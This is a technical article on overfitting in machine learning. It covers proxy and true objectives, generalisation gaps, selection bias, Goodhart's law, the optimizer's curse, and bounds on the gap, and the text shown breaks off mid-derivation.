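# Overfitting in machine learning: why a proxy and the true objective separate during optimisation

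## The true objective, its proxies, and what counts as overfitting

In machine learning, overfitting happens when a model fits accidental patterns in the data it learned from, and so performs better on those data than on new cases of the same kind. A spam filter trained on ten thousand old emails may learn to rely on a word that happened to occur in eleven spam messages and no legitimate ones. This lowers its error on the old emails but does not help it classify new ones. The *true objective* is what the filter's builders want from the model, usually its expected performance on new cases from the population it will serve. They cannot train on emails that nobody has sent yet, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that they optimise or use to choose between models.

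Overfitting is the separation of the proxy from the true objective as optimisation continues. Researchers use the word for at least three different separations, and some disputes about overfitting are about which one is meant. Distinguishing them requires some notation.

### Samples, losses and three sets of data

Take each case to be a pair $(x, y)$: an input $x$, such as the text of an email, and the right answer $y$. The population $P$ is the probability distribution that future cases come from, and a sample $S$ is a finite number $n$ of cases from it. A model $f$ turns an input into a prediction $f(x)$, and a loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number on how bad the prediction is. The simplest loss for classification is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The training loss is the average over the sample:

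$$\hat R_S(f) = \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

The population risk is the expected loss of a fixed model on a new case:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

Nobody can compute $R(f)$, because nobody knows $P$. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to make $\hat R_S(f)$ small. The difference $R(f) - \hat R_S(f)$ is the *generalisation gap*, and moving one term across gives

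$$R(f) = \hat R_S(f) + \text{gap}.$$

By definition, lowering the training loss lowers the population risk only if the gap between them grows by less than the training loss falls.

*Hyperparameters* are settings that training does not change, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) or the degree of a polynomial. Training loss is no use for choosing many of them, because when two models are nested, meaning that the richer one includes the simpler one as a special case, the richer one always fits the training data at least as well. *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* (Murray and Onken, 2019), a set of University of Edinburgh notes, illustrates this with a straight line and a constant. The line becomes the constant if its slope is zero, so it can never do worse on the training data, even when the data are pure noise.

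Practitioners therefore split their data into a training set for fitting parameters, a validation set for comparing hyperparameters, and a test set for estimating the performance of the model they finally choose. When Murray and Onken fitted polynomials to a small sample, training error fell steadily as the degree increased, while validation error was lowest at degree five and about equal from degree four to seven. They add that one might reasonably choose degree four because it gives a simpler curve.

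### The chain of stand-ins

The usual workflow uses a chain of proxies. Training loss stands in for the validation score, the validation score for the test score, the test score for population risk, and population risk for what the user wants. Any one of these proxies can stop tracking the quantity it stands in for, even while the others still track theirs.

Validation scores are computed on different data from the training loss, and often with a different measure. A classifier's users may care about accuracy, but accuracy changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. Engineers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, commonly cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the right answer. With two classes, a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 makes one error and incurs a loss of 0.92. If that probability falls to 0.001,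 the model still makes one error, but the loss rises to 6.9. Validation cross-entropy can therefore rise while validation accuracy stays the same, so whether an observer sees overfitting may depend on which curve they watch.

A validation score becomes a less reliable guide to the test score once it is used to choose the model. *Testing for Overfitting* (Schmidt, 2023) explains why. For a model fixed in advance, and a loss between 0 and 1, the average loss on $m$ fresh cases differs from the population risk by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 m}$. With 10,000 cases, the difference is at most about 1.4 percentage points with at least 95% probability. This guarantee holds only if the model is fixed before anyone looks at those cases. A model chosen for its validation score fails that condition on the validation set, just as a trained model fails it on the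 training set. Schmidt notes that gradient descent and tuning hyperparameters by cross-validation differ little in terms of the probability involved.

A test score can mislead about population risk because the test set is small, because people have tuned to it, or because it came from a different population than the one of interest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, separated these possibilities. They rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks by repeating the original collection procedure, then scored existing models on the old set $S$ and the new set $S'$. With $D$ and $D'$ for the populations behind the two sets, and $L$ for error, the difference splits into three parts:

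$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

The first bracket measures adaptation to the old test set, the second measures a difference between populations, and the third measures sampling error. On the new ImageNet images, accuracy dropped by 11 to 14 points, and sampling error could account for about one of them. Because the ranking of the models barely changed, Recht and colleagues attributed the rest to the second bracket rather than to years of tuning on the old images. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

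The remaining gap is between population risk and what the user wants. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that current methods read the handwritten digits of the MNIST benchmark with about 99.87% accuracy. It treats the value of such scores as a matter of construct validity, meaning whether a test measures what people take it to measure. Murray and Onken point to models of pneumonia risk in which asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk, a pattern produced by selection effects in the data. A model can predict well on such a population and still be a bad guide to which patients a hospital should send home. More test data from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because the estimate of population risk is sound. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, also notes many reasons why benchmark results fail to carry over to the real world.

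### Three separations under one name

An invented example illustrates the three usual meanings of overfitting. A team trains an image classifier for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and saves six checkpoints. The team scores each checkpoint on a validation set of 400 images and keeps the best. Afterwards, a colleague scores all six on 20,000 test images that were not used in any decision, so test accuracy is within about half a percentage point of accuracy in the population.

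| Epoch | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% | 74% |
| 10 | 86% | 78% | 79% |
| 20 | 93% | 84% | 81% |
| 40 | 97% | 80% | 80% |
| 100 | 100% | 76% | 77% |

The generalisation gap is the difference between training and test accuracy. It grows from 3 points at epoch 5 to 12 points at epoch 20, even though test accuracy improves from 74% to 81%. An *absolute decline* begins only after epoch 20, when test accuracy falls by 4 points while training accuracy keeps rising to 100%. The team picked epoch 20 for its validation accuracy of 84%, but that score is inflated by about 3 points, since the model's real accuracy is about 81%. This is *selection bias*. A validation score based on 400 images can easily be off by 2 points in either direction, and picking the highest score favours checkpoints whose scores are too high.

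If the team ships the checkpoint from epoch 20, the model will have a large gap and an overstated score, even though its performance has not declined.

All three uses are common. Schmidt's formal definition uses the gap, so a model overfits by more than $\varepsilon$ if $\hat R_S(f) < R(f) - \varepsilon$. *Calorimeter Shower Superresolution with Conditional Normalizing Flows* (2026), which is about simulating particle detectors, also uses the word for a big generalisation gap. By contrast, *Forget Me Not* (2025) gives the textbook definition as training accuracy rising while generalisation falls, and counts an epoch as overfitted when its test accuracy was at least as high as at the end of training. Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, mean overfitting through reuse of a test set. In over one hundred competitions, they compared the public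 rankings, where entrants could check their scores repeatedly, with the final rankings on data used once.

The three senses of overfitting are properties of different things. A gap is a property of one model and its training set. A decline is a property of a series of models, because an earlier checkpoint or a smaller model must have done better. Selection bias is a property of how a model was chosen. The question "Is this model overfitted?" can't be answered until the speaker says which sense they mean, and for a decline or selection bias, examining the model alone isn't enough to answer it.

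### Hard cases for the definitions

One-nearest-neighbour classification stores the training set and gives each new case the label of the closest stored case. Every training case is its own nearest neighbour, so training error is zero for a training set of any size, provided no two identical inputs have different labels. The gap then equals the population risk. Suppose there are two classes, noise has flipped a random 10% of all labels, and data are so plentiful that the nearest neighbour is practically a copy of the new case. The prediction fails when noise has flipped either the new case's label or its neighbour's, but not both, which happens $2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$ of the time. The best possible classifier would fail 10% of the time. With clean labels and well-separated classes, the same method would make almost no errors. Training error is zero in both situations, so it can't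 be used to tell them apart.

Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, objects to treating interpolation, the exact fitting of every training example, as another word for overfitting, because the dictionary sense of overfitting already includes poor prediction. By that definition, "benign overfitting", the current name for models that fit noisy data exactly but still predict well, is a contradiction in terms.

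One-nearest-neighbour also has no training run during which performance could decline. We can instead compare a sequence of classifiers that use the votes of the 50 nearest neighbours, then 20, then 5, then 1. Over this sequence, training error falls to zero and, in the noisy example, population risk rises from near 10% to 18%. This is an absolute decline in performance, but it is visible only once someone has chosen which classifiers to compare.

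A classifier with 100% training accuracy and 91% test accuracy is better than one with 85% and 84%, even though its gap is 9 points rather than 1. Murray and Onken report having seen people reject the model with the best validation error because its gap was larger, which they call misguided. They traced some cases to a sentence in a well-known textbook that defines overfitting as too large a gap. Sometimes a gap is even expected. *Physics-constrained neural search for model discrimination and complexity reduction in seed imbibition* (2026) fits small neural networks to repeated weighings of seeds as they soak up water. The training weighings deviate from their own average by only $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 82%, of the scatter of a single weighing, because they helped to form that average. A new weighing deviates from the exact mean by the full scatter. Training error below the noise level is therefore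 expected there and doesn't indicate a problem.

At the other extreme, a model that tosses a coin on a balanced two-class problem scores 50% on both the training data and new data. Its gap is zero, so it generalises perfectly by Schmidt's definition. Schmidt acknowledges this problem, noting that underfitting in the usual sense concerns the distance from the best attainable risk, which cannot be found by comparing training and test loss. *The Fourth Quadrant* (2026) addresses this by measuring both errors against a predictor that always outputs zero, whose training and test errors are set to 1. That baseline also has a gap of zero. The paper then studies models with training error above 1 and test error below 1, which do worse than the baseline on their training data but better on new data. Their gap is negative, and most people who saw this in ordinary practice would suspect a bug.

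In his 1997 textbook, Tom Mitchell tried to fix the definition by saying that a model overfits if some alternative has higher training error but lower error on new cases. Murray and Onken reply that almost every model ever fitted meets this condition. They are right if the alternative can be any function. If it must be an earlier checkpoint from the same run, Mitchell's definition describes an absolute decline in performance on new cases, which is usable.

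The popular definition, "too many parameters for the data", is worse than any of these. The classifier $\operatorname{sign}(\sin(\omega x))$ has a single parameter, $\omega$, yet if the training points lie at $x = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001$ and so on, some value of $\omega$ fits any labelling of them. One-nearest-neighbour has no parameters to adjust and interpolates all its training data. Conversely, some models with far more parameters than examples fit noise with little loss of accuracy on new data. Counting parameters works tolerably within one nested family and one method of fitting, as with the Edinburgh polynomials, which is probably where the intuition comes from. *What is overfitting?*, a philosophy of science abstract, distinguishes a train–test concept of overfitting from a second concept, on which a model overfits if a simpler one generalises better. It argues that benign overfitting looks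 paradoxical only under the second concept, and adds that the measure of simplicity is "usually in the eye of the beholder".

### Failures that resemble overfitting

An underfitted model misses real structure in the data, so it does badly on both training cases and new ones. Lecture slides from LMU Munich's *Introduction to Machine Learning* show an underfitted model with 12% training error and 10% test error, next to a model of suitable shape with 8% and 6%. Seeing that 10% is poor requires a comparison with the second model or with the lowest achievable error. A large model can also underfit and overfit at once, oversimplifying some aspects of a problem while fitting noise in others, and Murray and Onken believe most do.

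Memorisation means storing particular training examples. It is one way to overfit, but it is often harmless. For example, a translation system that has stored a rare idiom with its correct translation will translate that idiom well. A model can also overfit without memorising. A regression that includes forty irrelevant columns stores no training examples, but it still predicts worse than a regression without those columns.

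Contamination, the presence of test examples or their answers in the training data, makes the test score an unreliable measure of generalisation. It raises the test score towards the training score, which shrinks the gap between them. A team that checks for overfitting by looking for a large gap will think a contaminated model generalises unusually well.

Under distribution shift, the population itself has changed. A fraud detector fitted to last year's transactions may have had a negligible gap between its performance on the training data and on last year's population, and still fail on this year's. Testing it on fresh cases from the old population, if they are available, distinguishes overfitting from shift, because a shortfall due to overfitting also appears on those cases, while one due to shift does not.

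### Overfitting as a case of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once officials try to use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Sohl-Dickstein (2022), in *Too much efficiency makes everything worse*, argues that overfitting is an instance of this law. At first, optimising the proxy also improves the goal, because the two are similar. Once the optimiser has exploited that similarity, the proxy keeps improving while the goal stalls. With still more optimisation, the goal gets worse, and ends up much worse than if one had done nothing. Sohl-Dickstein calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law. He describes it as extremely general in machine learning, mostly regardless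 of the goal, the proxy or the model architecture.

His footnotes are more careful than the main text. In one, he reserves "overfitting" for the gap that opens when the proxy becomes better than the goal, and says that the goal getting worse in absolute terms needs a separate name. In another, he admits that his claim of generality glosses over a lot of variation between models with few parameters, about enough to fit the data, and very many. He even lists making the model much bigger as a remedy, based on a toy example in which 10 parameters do far worse than 10,000. If size can remove the decline, architecture matters, at least in that respect.

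There are other reasons to treat the strong version as a thesis to test. *Forget Me Not* reports that modern networks trained on standard datasets without label noise do not overfit in the traditional sense of declining test performance, although they do get some test cases wrong that they once got right, which average accuracy does not show. The seed study does find a decline, but it is tiny. Test error was lowest after 500 iterations and 3% higher after 20,000, an average rise of 4 milligrams, with a standard deviation of 6 milligrams between different splits of the data. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved, in a formal model of Goodhart's law, that the outcome depends critically on how the discrepancy between goal and measure is distributed. Heavy tails, meaning a real chance of enormous discrepancies, make a harmful outcome more likely. That is hard to reconcile with the view that the choice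 of proxy mostly does not matter.

In testable form, the thesis is that for most goals, proxies and architectures, sufficiently hard optimisation of the proxy eventually lowers the true objective. Evidence against it would be common cases in which the proxy reaches its limit and the objective stays near its best. A stronger claim is that optimisation eventually leaves the objective worse than if one had done nothing. In the invented table, the classifier has declined by epoch 100 but is still 16 points better than it was at epoch 1.

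Sohl-Dickstein also notes that the obvious explanation, the optimiser's curse, is incomplete. When a score is imperfect, the option with the best score tends to be one whose score is too high. This explains why the gap between proxy and goal grows, but not why performance on the goal gets worse.

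## Why a gap appears for any learner that adapts to its data

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), a paper in decision analysis, showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates each with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that option overestimates its value by 0.85 on average.

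Training a model works the same way, with losses in place of values. For any one model $f$, picked without looking at the sample, the training loss is the population risk plus an error specific to that sample:

$$\hat R_S(f) = R(f) + e_S(f), \qquad \mathbb{E}[e_S(f)] = 0.$$

A learner compares models by their training loss $\hat R_S$. Among models of similar risk, those with the lowest training loss are the ones whose errors $e_S$ happen to be negative. The learner therefore tends to choose a model whose training loss understates its risk, so the generalisation gap of the chosen model, $-e_S$, is positive on average.

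A person who chooses which result to report can overfit just as an algorithm can. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, imagine a researcher who measures 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene that correlates best with weight change. Suppose no gene has any real connection with weight, and the genes vary independently. Each sample correlation then has a standard deviation of about 0.03, but the largest of the 2,000 averages about 0.11. In new data, the selected gene's correlation would average zero, so the reported correlation is biased upward. If one gene had a much stronger true correlation than the others, it would be selected in almost every sample, and the bias would be small. The bias therefore depends on how much the selection reflects sampling error rather than real differences between genes.

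### A proof for learners that minimise training loss

The informal argument becomes a short proof when the learner returns the model with the lowest training loss. Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of models it can choose from and $\hat f$ the one it returns. On every sample, $\hat f$ has a training loss at least as low as that of any particular model $f$ in the class. Averaging over samples gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat R_S(\hat f)] \le \mathbb{E}[\hat R_S(f)] = R(f)$. This is true for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$, including the best one. And since $\hat f$ belongs to the class too, its risk cannot be lower than the best in the class. Therefore

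$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R_S(\hat f)] \;\le\; \min_{f \in \mathcal F} R(f) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)].$$

Xu and Raginsky (2017) derive the first inequality in one line in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*. It is the general fact that the average of a minimum is at most the minimum of the averages. The proof does not depend on the kind of model, which could be a polynomial, a decision tree or a transformer, or on the number of parameters.

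A gap appears even when the learner chooses between only two models. Suppose the labels are fair coin tosses and the models are "always heads" and "always tails", so each has a true error of 50%. With 100 training labels, the learner picks whichever face came up more often, and its training error averages 46%, 4 points below its true error. The first inequality is strict whenever some samples give another model a strictly lower training error than the truly best one. This happens in nearly every real problem, since otherwise the learner would have nothing to learn from its data.

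The middle term, the best risk in the class, splits the gap into two parts. The distance from the training loss up to the best risk is the amount by which the training loss is too low. The distance from the best risk up to the chosen model's risk is a real loss in performance, because noise caused the learner to choose a worse model. In the coin example, the whole gap is of the first kind, since neither classifier is worse than the other.

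Many learners minimise training loss plus a penalty, such as a multiple of the squared size of the weights. If the penalty depends only on the model, the same proof works for the sum of loss and penalty. The chosen model's penalty appears on both sides and cancels, so the expected gap is still at least zero. If a learner stops within $\delta$ of the lowest training loss, its expected gap is at least $-\delta$.

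The proof covers only the gap in the loss used for training. For a network trained on cross-entropy, it does not guarantee a gap in accuracy, though one is likely for the same reasons.

### The size of the gap under squared error

For squared error there is an exact formula, due to the statistician Bradley Efron. Keep the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ fixed, and let each label be $y_i = \mu_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu_i$ is the true average at that input and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. Fit any model to these labels and call its predictions $\hat y_i$. Then draw a fresh label $y_i^*$ at each of the same inputs. Expanding the squares gives

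$$\mathbb{E}(y_i^* - \hat y_i)^2 = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}(\mu_i - \hat y_i)^2$$

$$\mathbb{E}(y_i - \hat y_i)^2 = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}(\mu_i - \hat y_i)^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i)$$

The first line has no cross term because the fresh noise played no part in producing $\hat y_i$, which is the key step in the proof given in *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2013). The old noise did play a part, so in the second line the cross term survives. Subtracting, and averaging over the $n$ cases, gives

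$$\text{expected gap} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i).$$

*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) describes the covariances as self-influence terms. Each measures how far noise in a label pulls the model's prediction towards that label. Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024) stress in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* that the formula needs no assumptions about the fitting procedure.

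Ordinary least squares with $p$ coefficients is the standard example. Its predictions are a fixed linear function of the labels, $\hat y = Hy$ with $H = X(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top$, where $X$ is the table of inputs. So $\mathrm{Cov}(y_i, \hat y_i) = \sigma^2 H_{ii}$, and the diagonal entries of $H$ sum to $p$. The expected gap is therefore $2p\sigma^2/n$.

Take $n = 100$, $p = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, and suppose the linear model is correct. The true coefficients have an expected squared error of 1.0 on both the training labels and fresh labels. The fitted coefficients have an expected training error of $\sigma^2(1 - p/n) = 0.9$ and an expected error on fresh labels of $\sigma^2(1 + p/n) = 1.1$. Fitting some of the noise lowers the training error by 0.1 without improving the predictions. Fresh labels have different noise, so the error on them rises by 0.1. Each effect accounts for half of the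 gap of 0.2.

These figures are averages over samples, so a single sample with the opposite result does not contradict them. With normal noise, the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.14 across samples, so in roughly one sample in twelve the fitted model does better on fresh labels than on its own training labels.

Statisticians divide the sum of the covariances by $\sigma^2$ and call the result the *degrees of freedom* of the fit. For least squares on columns chosen in advance, it equals the number of coefficients, but for other procedures the two can be very different. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (2014) compares best subset selection, which searches all subsets of a given size, with the lasso, which shrinks coefficients and sets some to zero. At the same expected number of variables, training error generally understates prediction error by far more for best subset selection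 than for the lasso.

Searching for a model adapts to the data, just as fitting its coefficients does, so it also adds to the gap. Suppose the labels are pure normal noise and a procedure keeps the best-fitting of ten orthogonal columns. The final model has one coefficient but about 3.8 degrees of freedom. With 100 cases and $\sigma^2 = 1$, its expected gap is 0.076, compared with 0.02 for a column chosen beforehand. A report that describes only the final model would omit the search that causes most of this gap.

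Interpolation is the extreme case. If $\hat y_i = y_i$, every covariance is $\sigma^2$ and the degrees of freedom are $n$. The training error is zero and the expected error on fresh labels at the same inputs is $2\sigma^2$, so every interpolating model, good or bad, has a gap of $2\sigma^2$.

The covariance formula measures error on fresh labels at the old inputs, but in practice models are used on new inputs. In the worked regression the difference is slight. If the inputs are normally distributed, the expected error is 1.11 at new inputs rather than 1.10 at the old ones. For interpolating models the difference can be large. Patil and colleagues point out that an interpolator can approach the lowest possible error at new inputs as the data grow, while its error on fresh labels at the old inputs stays $\sigma^2$ above that minimum. The formula is correct for the old inputs, but it doesn't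 show how well interpolation works in general.

A second identity covers any loss, any learner and new inputs as well. Let $f_S$ be the model trained on $S$. Replace one training case, chosen at random, with a fresh case $z'$, retrain, and call the new model $f_{S'}$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that

$$\text{expected gap} = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f_S, z') - \ell(f_{S'}, z')\big],$$

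where $\ell(f, z')$ is the loss of model $f$ on $z'$. The first term is the population risk, because $f_S$ was trained without $z'$. The second is the expected training loss, because $z'$ is now an ordinary training case for $f_{S'}$. In words, the expected gap is exactly how much it helps a model, on a given case, to have had that case in its training set. Memorising a rare idiom makes this difference large for that idiom. Learning that English sentences usually have verbs makes it tiny, because any one sentence could be left out without changing the lesson.

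### Upper limits on the gap

Both identities require a calculation for each learner, which is rarely possible for a neural network. Theorists therefore look for upper bounds on the gap that they can derive with less information.

Xu and Raginsky limit the gap by the mutual information $I(S; \hat f)$ between the sample and the learner's output. Mutual information measures how much seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the sample, and it is zero when the two are independent. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound is

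$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f) - \hat R_S(\hat f)]\,\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{I(S;\hat f)}{2n}}.$$

In the coin example, the output is one of two classifiers, so it carries at most $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ nats of information about the sample. With 100 labels, the bound on the average gap is 5.9 points, and the actual gap was 4.0. A choice among $k$ models carries at most $\log k$ nats, so for a million models and 10,000 cases the average gap is at most 2.6 points.

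Xu and Raginsky extended an earlier result by Russo and Zou, who use the same idea to compare ways of exploring data. In Alice's study, their bound on the bias is about 0.12, close to the actual bias of 0.11. If she instead reported a gene drawn at random from her top 100, the bound would fall to about 0.08, because her choice would depend less on the exact errors. A colleague, Bob, first plots average expression, drops the genes with low activity, and then picks the best correlation. Russo and Zou expect the plotting to add less bias than the final pick, because he learns less from it about which correlations happen to be too high.

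The information bound limits how large the gap can be, but a learner whose output reveals a lot about its data can still have a small gap. For example, a program could attach an unused copy of the training data to its model file. Its output would then reveal the whole sample, but the gap would not change. The bound can also be useless for ordinary learners. The exact mean of a set of continuous measurements carries infinite information about the set, in this technical sense, although its gap is small. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms* (2021) improves the bound by measuring information about a random subset of the data instead. For the mean of normally distributed measurements, the information about any single measurement is finite and shrinks as the sample grows.

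Uniform bounds, an older approach, limit the gap for every model in the class at once, so they hold for whichever model the learner returns. For a finite class of $k$ models, the derivation starts from the limit Schmidt gives on the chance that a single fixed model is off by more than $\varepsilon$. The chance that at least one of the $k$ models is off by that much is at most $k$ times that limit. With 10,000 cases and 95% probability, the margin rises from about 1.4 percentage points for one model to 3.0 for a million. The increase is small because the margin depends on $k$ only through its logarithm.

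The margin is much smaller if some model in the class makes no errors at all and the learner returns one with no training errors. The proof then only has to show that a bad model is unlikely to get all 10,000 training cases right by chance, and the true error is at most 0.17% with the same probability.

Classes with infinitely many models need another measure of size, such as the number of different labellings the class can produce on $n$ points. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension gives a bound similar to the one for finite classes. The one-parameter sine classifier has an infinite VC dimension.

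Another approach is Rademacher complexity. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, introduce it with a thought experiment: split the sample at random into two halves and ask how differently some model in the class could score on them. If a model could do very well on one half and very badly on the other, whatever the split, then the class can fit noise. Formally, each case receives a random sign, $+1$ or $-1$, and the complexity $\mathfrak R_n$ is the best average match that the class can achieve with those signs. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, every model in the class satisfies

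$$R(f) \le \hat R_S(f) + 2\,\mathfrak R_n + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\mathfrak R_n$ is the complexity of the class once the loss is applied. For linear functions with weights of length at most $B$, on inputs of length at most $r$, the complexity before applying the loss is at most $Br/\sqrt n$. The number of weights does not appear, so a linear model with a million small weights can have a lower limit than one with ten large weights.

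A class-wide limit has to allow for the worst model in the class, even if training never reaches it. For large networks, the limit is often too high to be informative. *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (Li and Xu, 2026) therefore derives limits specific to the trained model.

### Learners that break a premise

The selection argument assumes that the choice of model depends on the scores. A program that returns the same spam filter whatever emails it receives has no gap on average, but it also learns nothing from them. Held-out data are more useful because a model can learn from the training data, and its score on the held-out data will still match its true performance on average. This no longer holds once someone scores many models on the held-out data and keeps the best.

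Suppose a network trains in a single pass, seeing each case once in random order, and an engineer records its loss on each case just before the update that uses it. The weights at that moment depend only on earlier cases, so the recorded loss is an unbiased estimate of the network's current population risk, and the gradient of that loss is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the population risk. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) concludes that a learner fed with fresh data performs stochastic gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method for training networks, on its generalisation error. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (2019) goes further and concludes that overfitting does not occur in one-epoch training.

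Aitchison (2024), in *Why you don't overfit, and don't need Bayes*, uses this to explain why language models trained for one epoch on huge datasets show little overfitting. In a second epoch, he explains, the weights already depend on each case, so the loss on that case is no longer a fair estimate, as *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) also notes. Training on repeated data optimises the fit to the finite sample. If no two inputs are identical, a flexible network that minimises cross-entropy on that sample gives every training label a probability of 1, even where the true probability is 0.7.

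This exception covers only losses recorded before each update. A model trained for one epoch can still score better on its training data than on new data. Suppose a learner estimates an average from a stream of 100 measurements with variance 1. It starts at the first measurement, and after the $t$-th it moves $1/t$ of the way towards the new value. This is single-pass gradient descent with a shrinking step size, and it ends at the mean of all 100 measurements. Each loss recorded before an update is unbiased for the current estimate's expected loss on new data. But the final estimate depends on all 100 measurements, so its expected squared error is 0.99 on them and 1.01 on new ones. The gap of 0.02 matches the least-squares formula with $p = 1$.

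The exception also requires each case to be a fresh draw from the same population. Duplicate documents in a text collection act like a partial second epoch, and a stream whose topics drift over time does not draw every case from the same population. Aitchison concedes that a model which starts out overfitted may still be overfitted after a little single-pass training.

The remaining premise, that the learner selects for low training loss, makes the gap positive. Without it, adaptation can produce a gap of either sign. For example, a classifier could store its training set, give each stored case the opposite of its recorded label, and toss a coin for everything else. It would adapt to its data as much as any other memoriser, but on balanced two-class data its training error would be 100% and its error on new cases 50%, a gap of minus 50 percentage points.

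Zhang's *Comment* (2004), a response to Efron, gives a sufficient condition for squared error: if raising a label never lowers the model's prediction at that point, the covariance between label and prediction is at least zero, and training error is not biased upwards. If raising a label never raises its own prediction, training error is unbiased or biased upwards. Least squares fitted by gradient descent from zero, with small steps, meets the first condition even if it stops before reaching the minimum, so its expected gap is non-negative. A procedure that discards outliers does not always meet the first condition. As one label rises, its prediction rises too, until the procedure discards the case and the prediction falls back. The total covariance may well still be positive, but Zhang's condition no longer guarantees that it is at least zero.

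### A gap without a decline

The expected gap cannot be negative for learners that minimise training loss, and it is positive in almost any real problem. Its size depends on the learner and the data. In a rejoinder printed with Zhang's comment, Efron notes that the bias in training error is usually only of order $1/n$. In the least-squares example, increasing the number of cases from 100 to 10,000 shrinks the gap from 0.2 to 0.002, which is too small for most users to notice.

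The gap also does not determine whether more fitting makes predictions worse. In the earlier regression with 100 cases and $\sigma^2 = 1$, adding ten columns to the original ten doubles the gap from 0.2 to 0.4 by the formula, whatever the new columns contain. If they are irrelevant, expected training error falls from 0.9 to 0.8 and expected error on fresh labels rises from 1.1 to 1.2. If instead they help predict the labels, and omitting them had added 0.3 to both errors, expected training error falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and expected error on fresh labels falls from 1.4 to 1.2, even though the gap still doubles.

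*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) made a similar comparison for neural networks, between ordinary training, which reuses a finite dataset, and training in which every step uses new data. In modern settings, the two kinds of network had similar test performance. The difference was larger with small samples and without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). According to the paper, it can be large even in simple linear regression.

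## Why true performance can fall while training still improves

As a model fits its training set more closely, it usually captures more of the real pattern, which improves its performance on new cases, and more of the noise, which worsens it. Performance on new cases falls once the added harm from the noise exceeds the added benefit from the pattern. For squared error, the bias–variance decomposition separates these two effects.

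Fix an input $x$ whose label is $\mu(x)$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Imagine training the same method on many samples, and let $\bar f(x)$ be the average of its predictions at $x$. The expected error on a fresh label $y$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,(y - f_S(x))^2 = \sigma^2 + \big(\bar f(x) - \mu(x)\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\big(f_S(x) - \bar f(x)\big)^2.$$

The cross terms vanish because the fresh noise is independent of the training sample and deviations from an average have mean zero. No model can remove the $\sigma^2$ term. The middle term, the squared bias, is the squared error of the average prediction. The right-hand term, the variance, measures how much predictions change between training samples. A model that always predicts zero has no variance but usually a large bias. With plentiful data, one-nearest-neighbour has almost no bias, but it copies the noise in a single label, so its variance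 is about $\sigma^2$.

The trade-off between bias and variance also occurs during a single training run, although textbooks usually plot it against model size. If the weights start at zero, the untrained model is the same whatever training set is drawn, so its variance is zero. As training continues, bias shrinks and variance grows. For linear regression, an exact formula gives the point at which the total error starts to rise.

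### The calculation for one direction

Suppose the labels are a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and training is gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani and Saxe, 2017) and *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) solve this case by rotating the inputs to the principal axes of the sample. The rotated inputs are uncorrelated in the sample, so each weight learns independently of the others.

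Take one such direction. Let $w$ be its true weight and $\lambda$ the average squared input along it in the sample, called its spread here. Least squares would estimate the weight as $\hat w = w + e$, where the error $e$ has mean zero and variance

$$v = \frac{\sigma^2}{n\lambda}.$$

Gradient flow moves the current weight $b$ towards $\hat w$ at a speed proportional to the spread. With a suitable unit of time,

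$$\frac{db}{dt} = \lambda(\hat w - b), \qquad\text{so}\qquad b(t) = u\,\hat w, \quad u = 1 - e^{-\lambda t}.$$

The fraction $u$ rises from 0 towards 1. The weight's error is $b - w = -(1-u)w + ue$. Squaring and averaging over the noise gives

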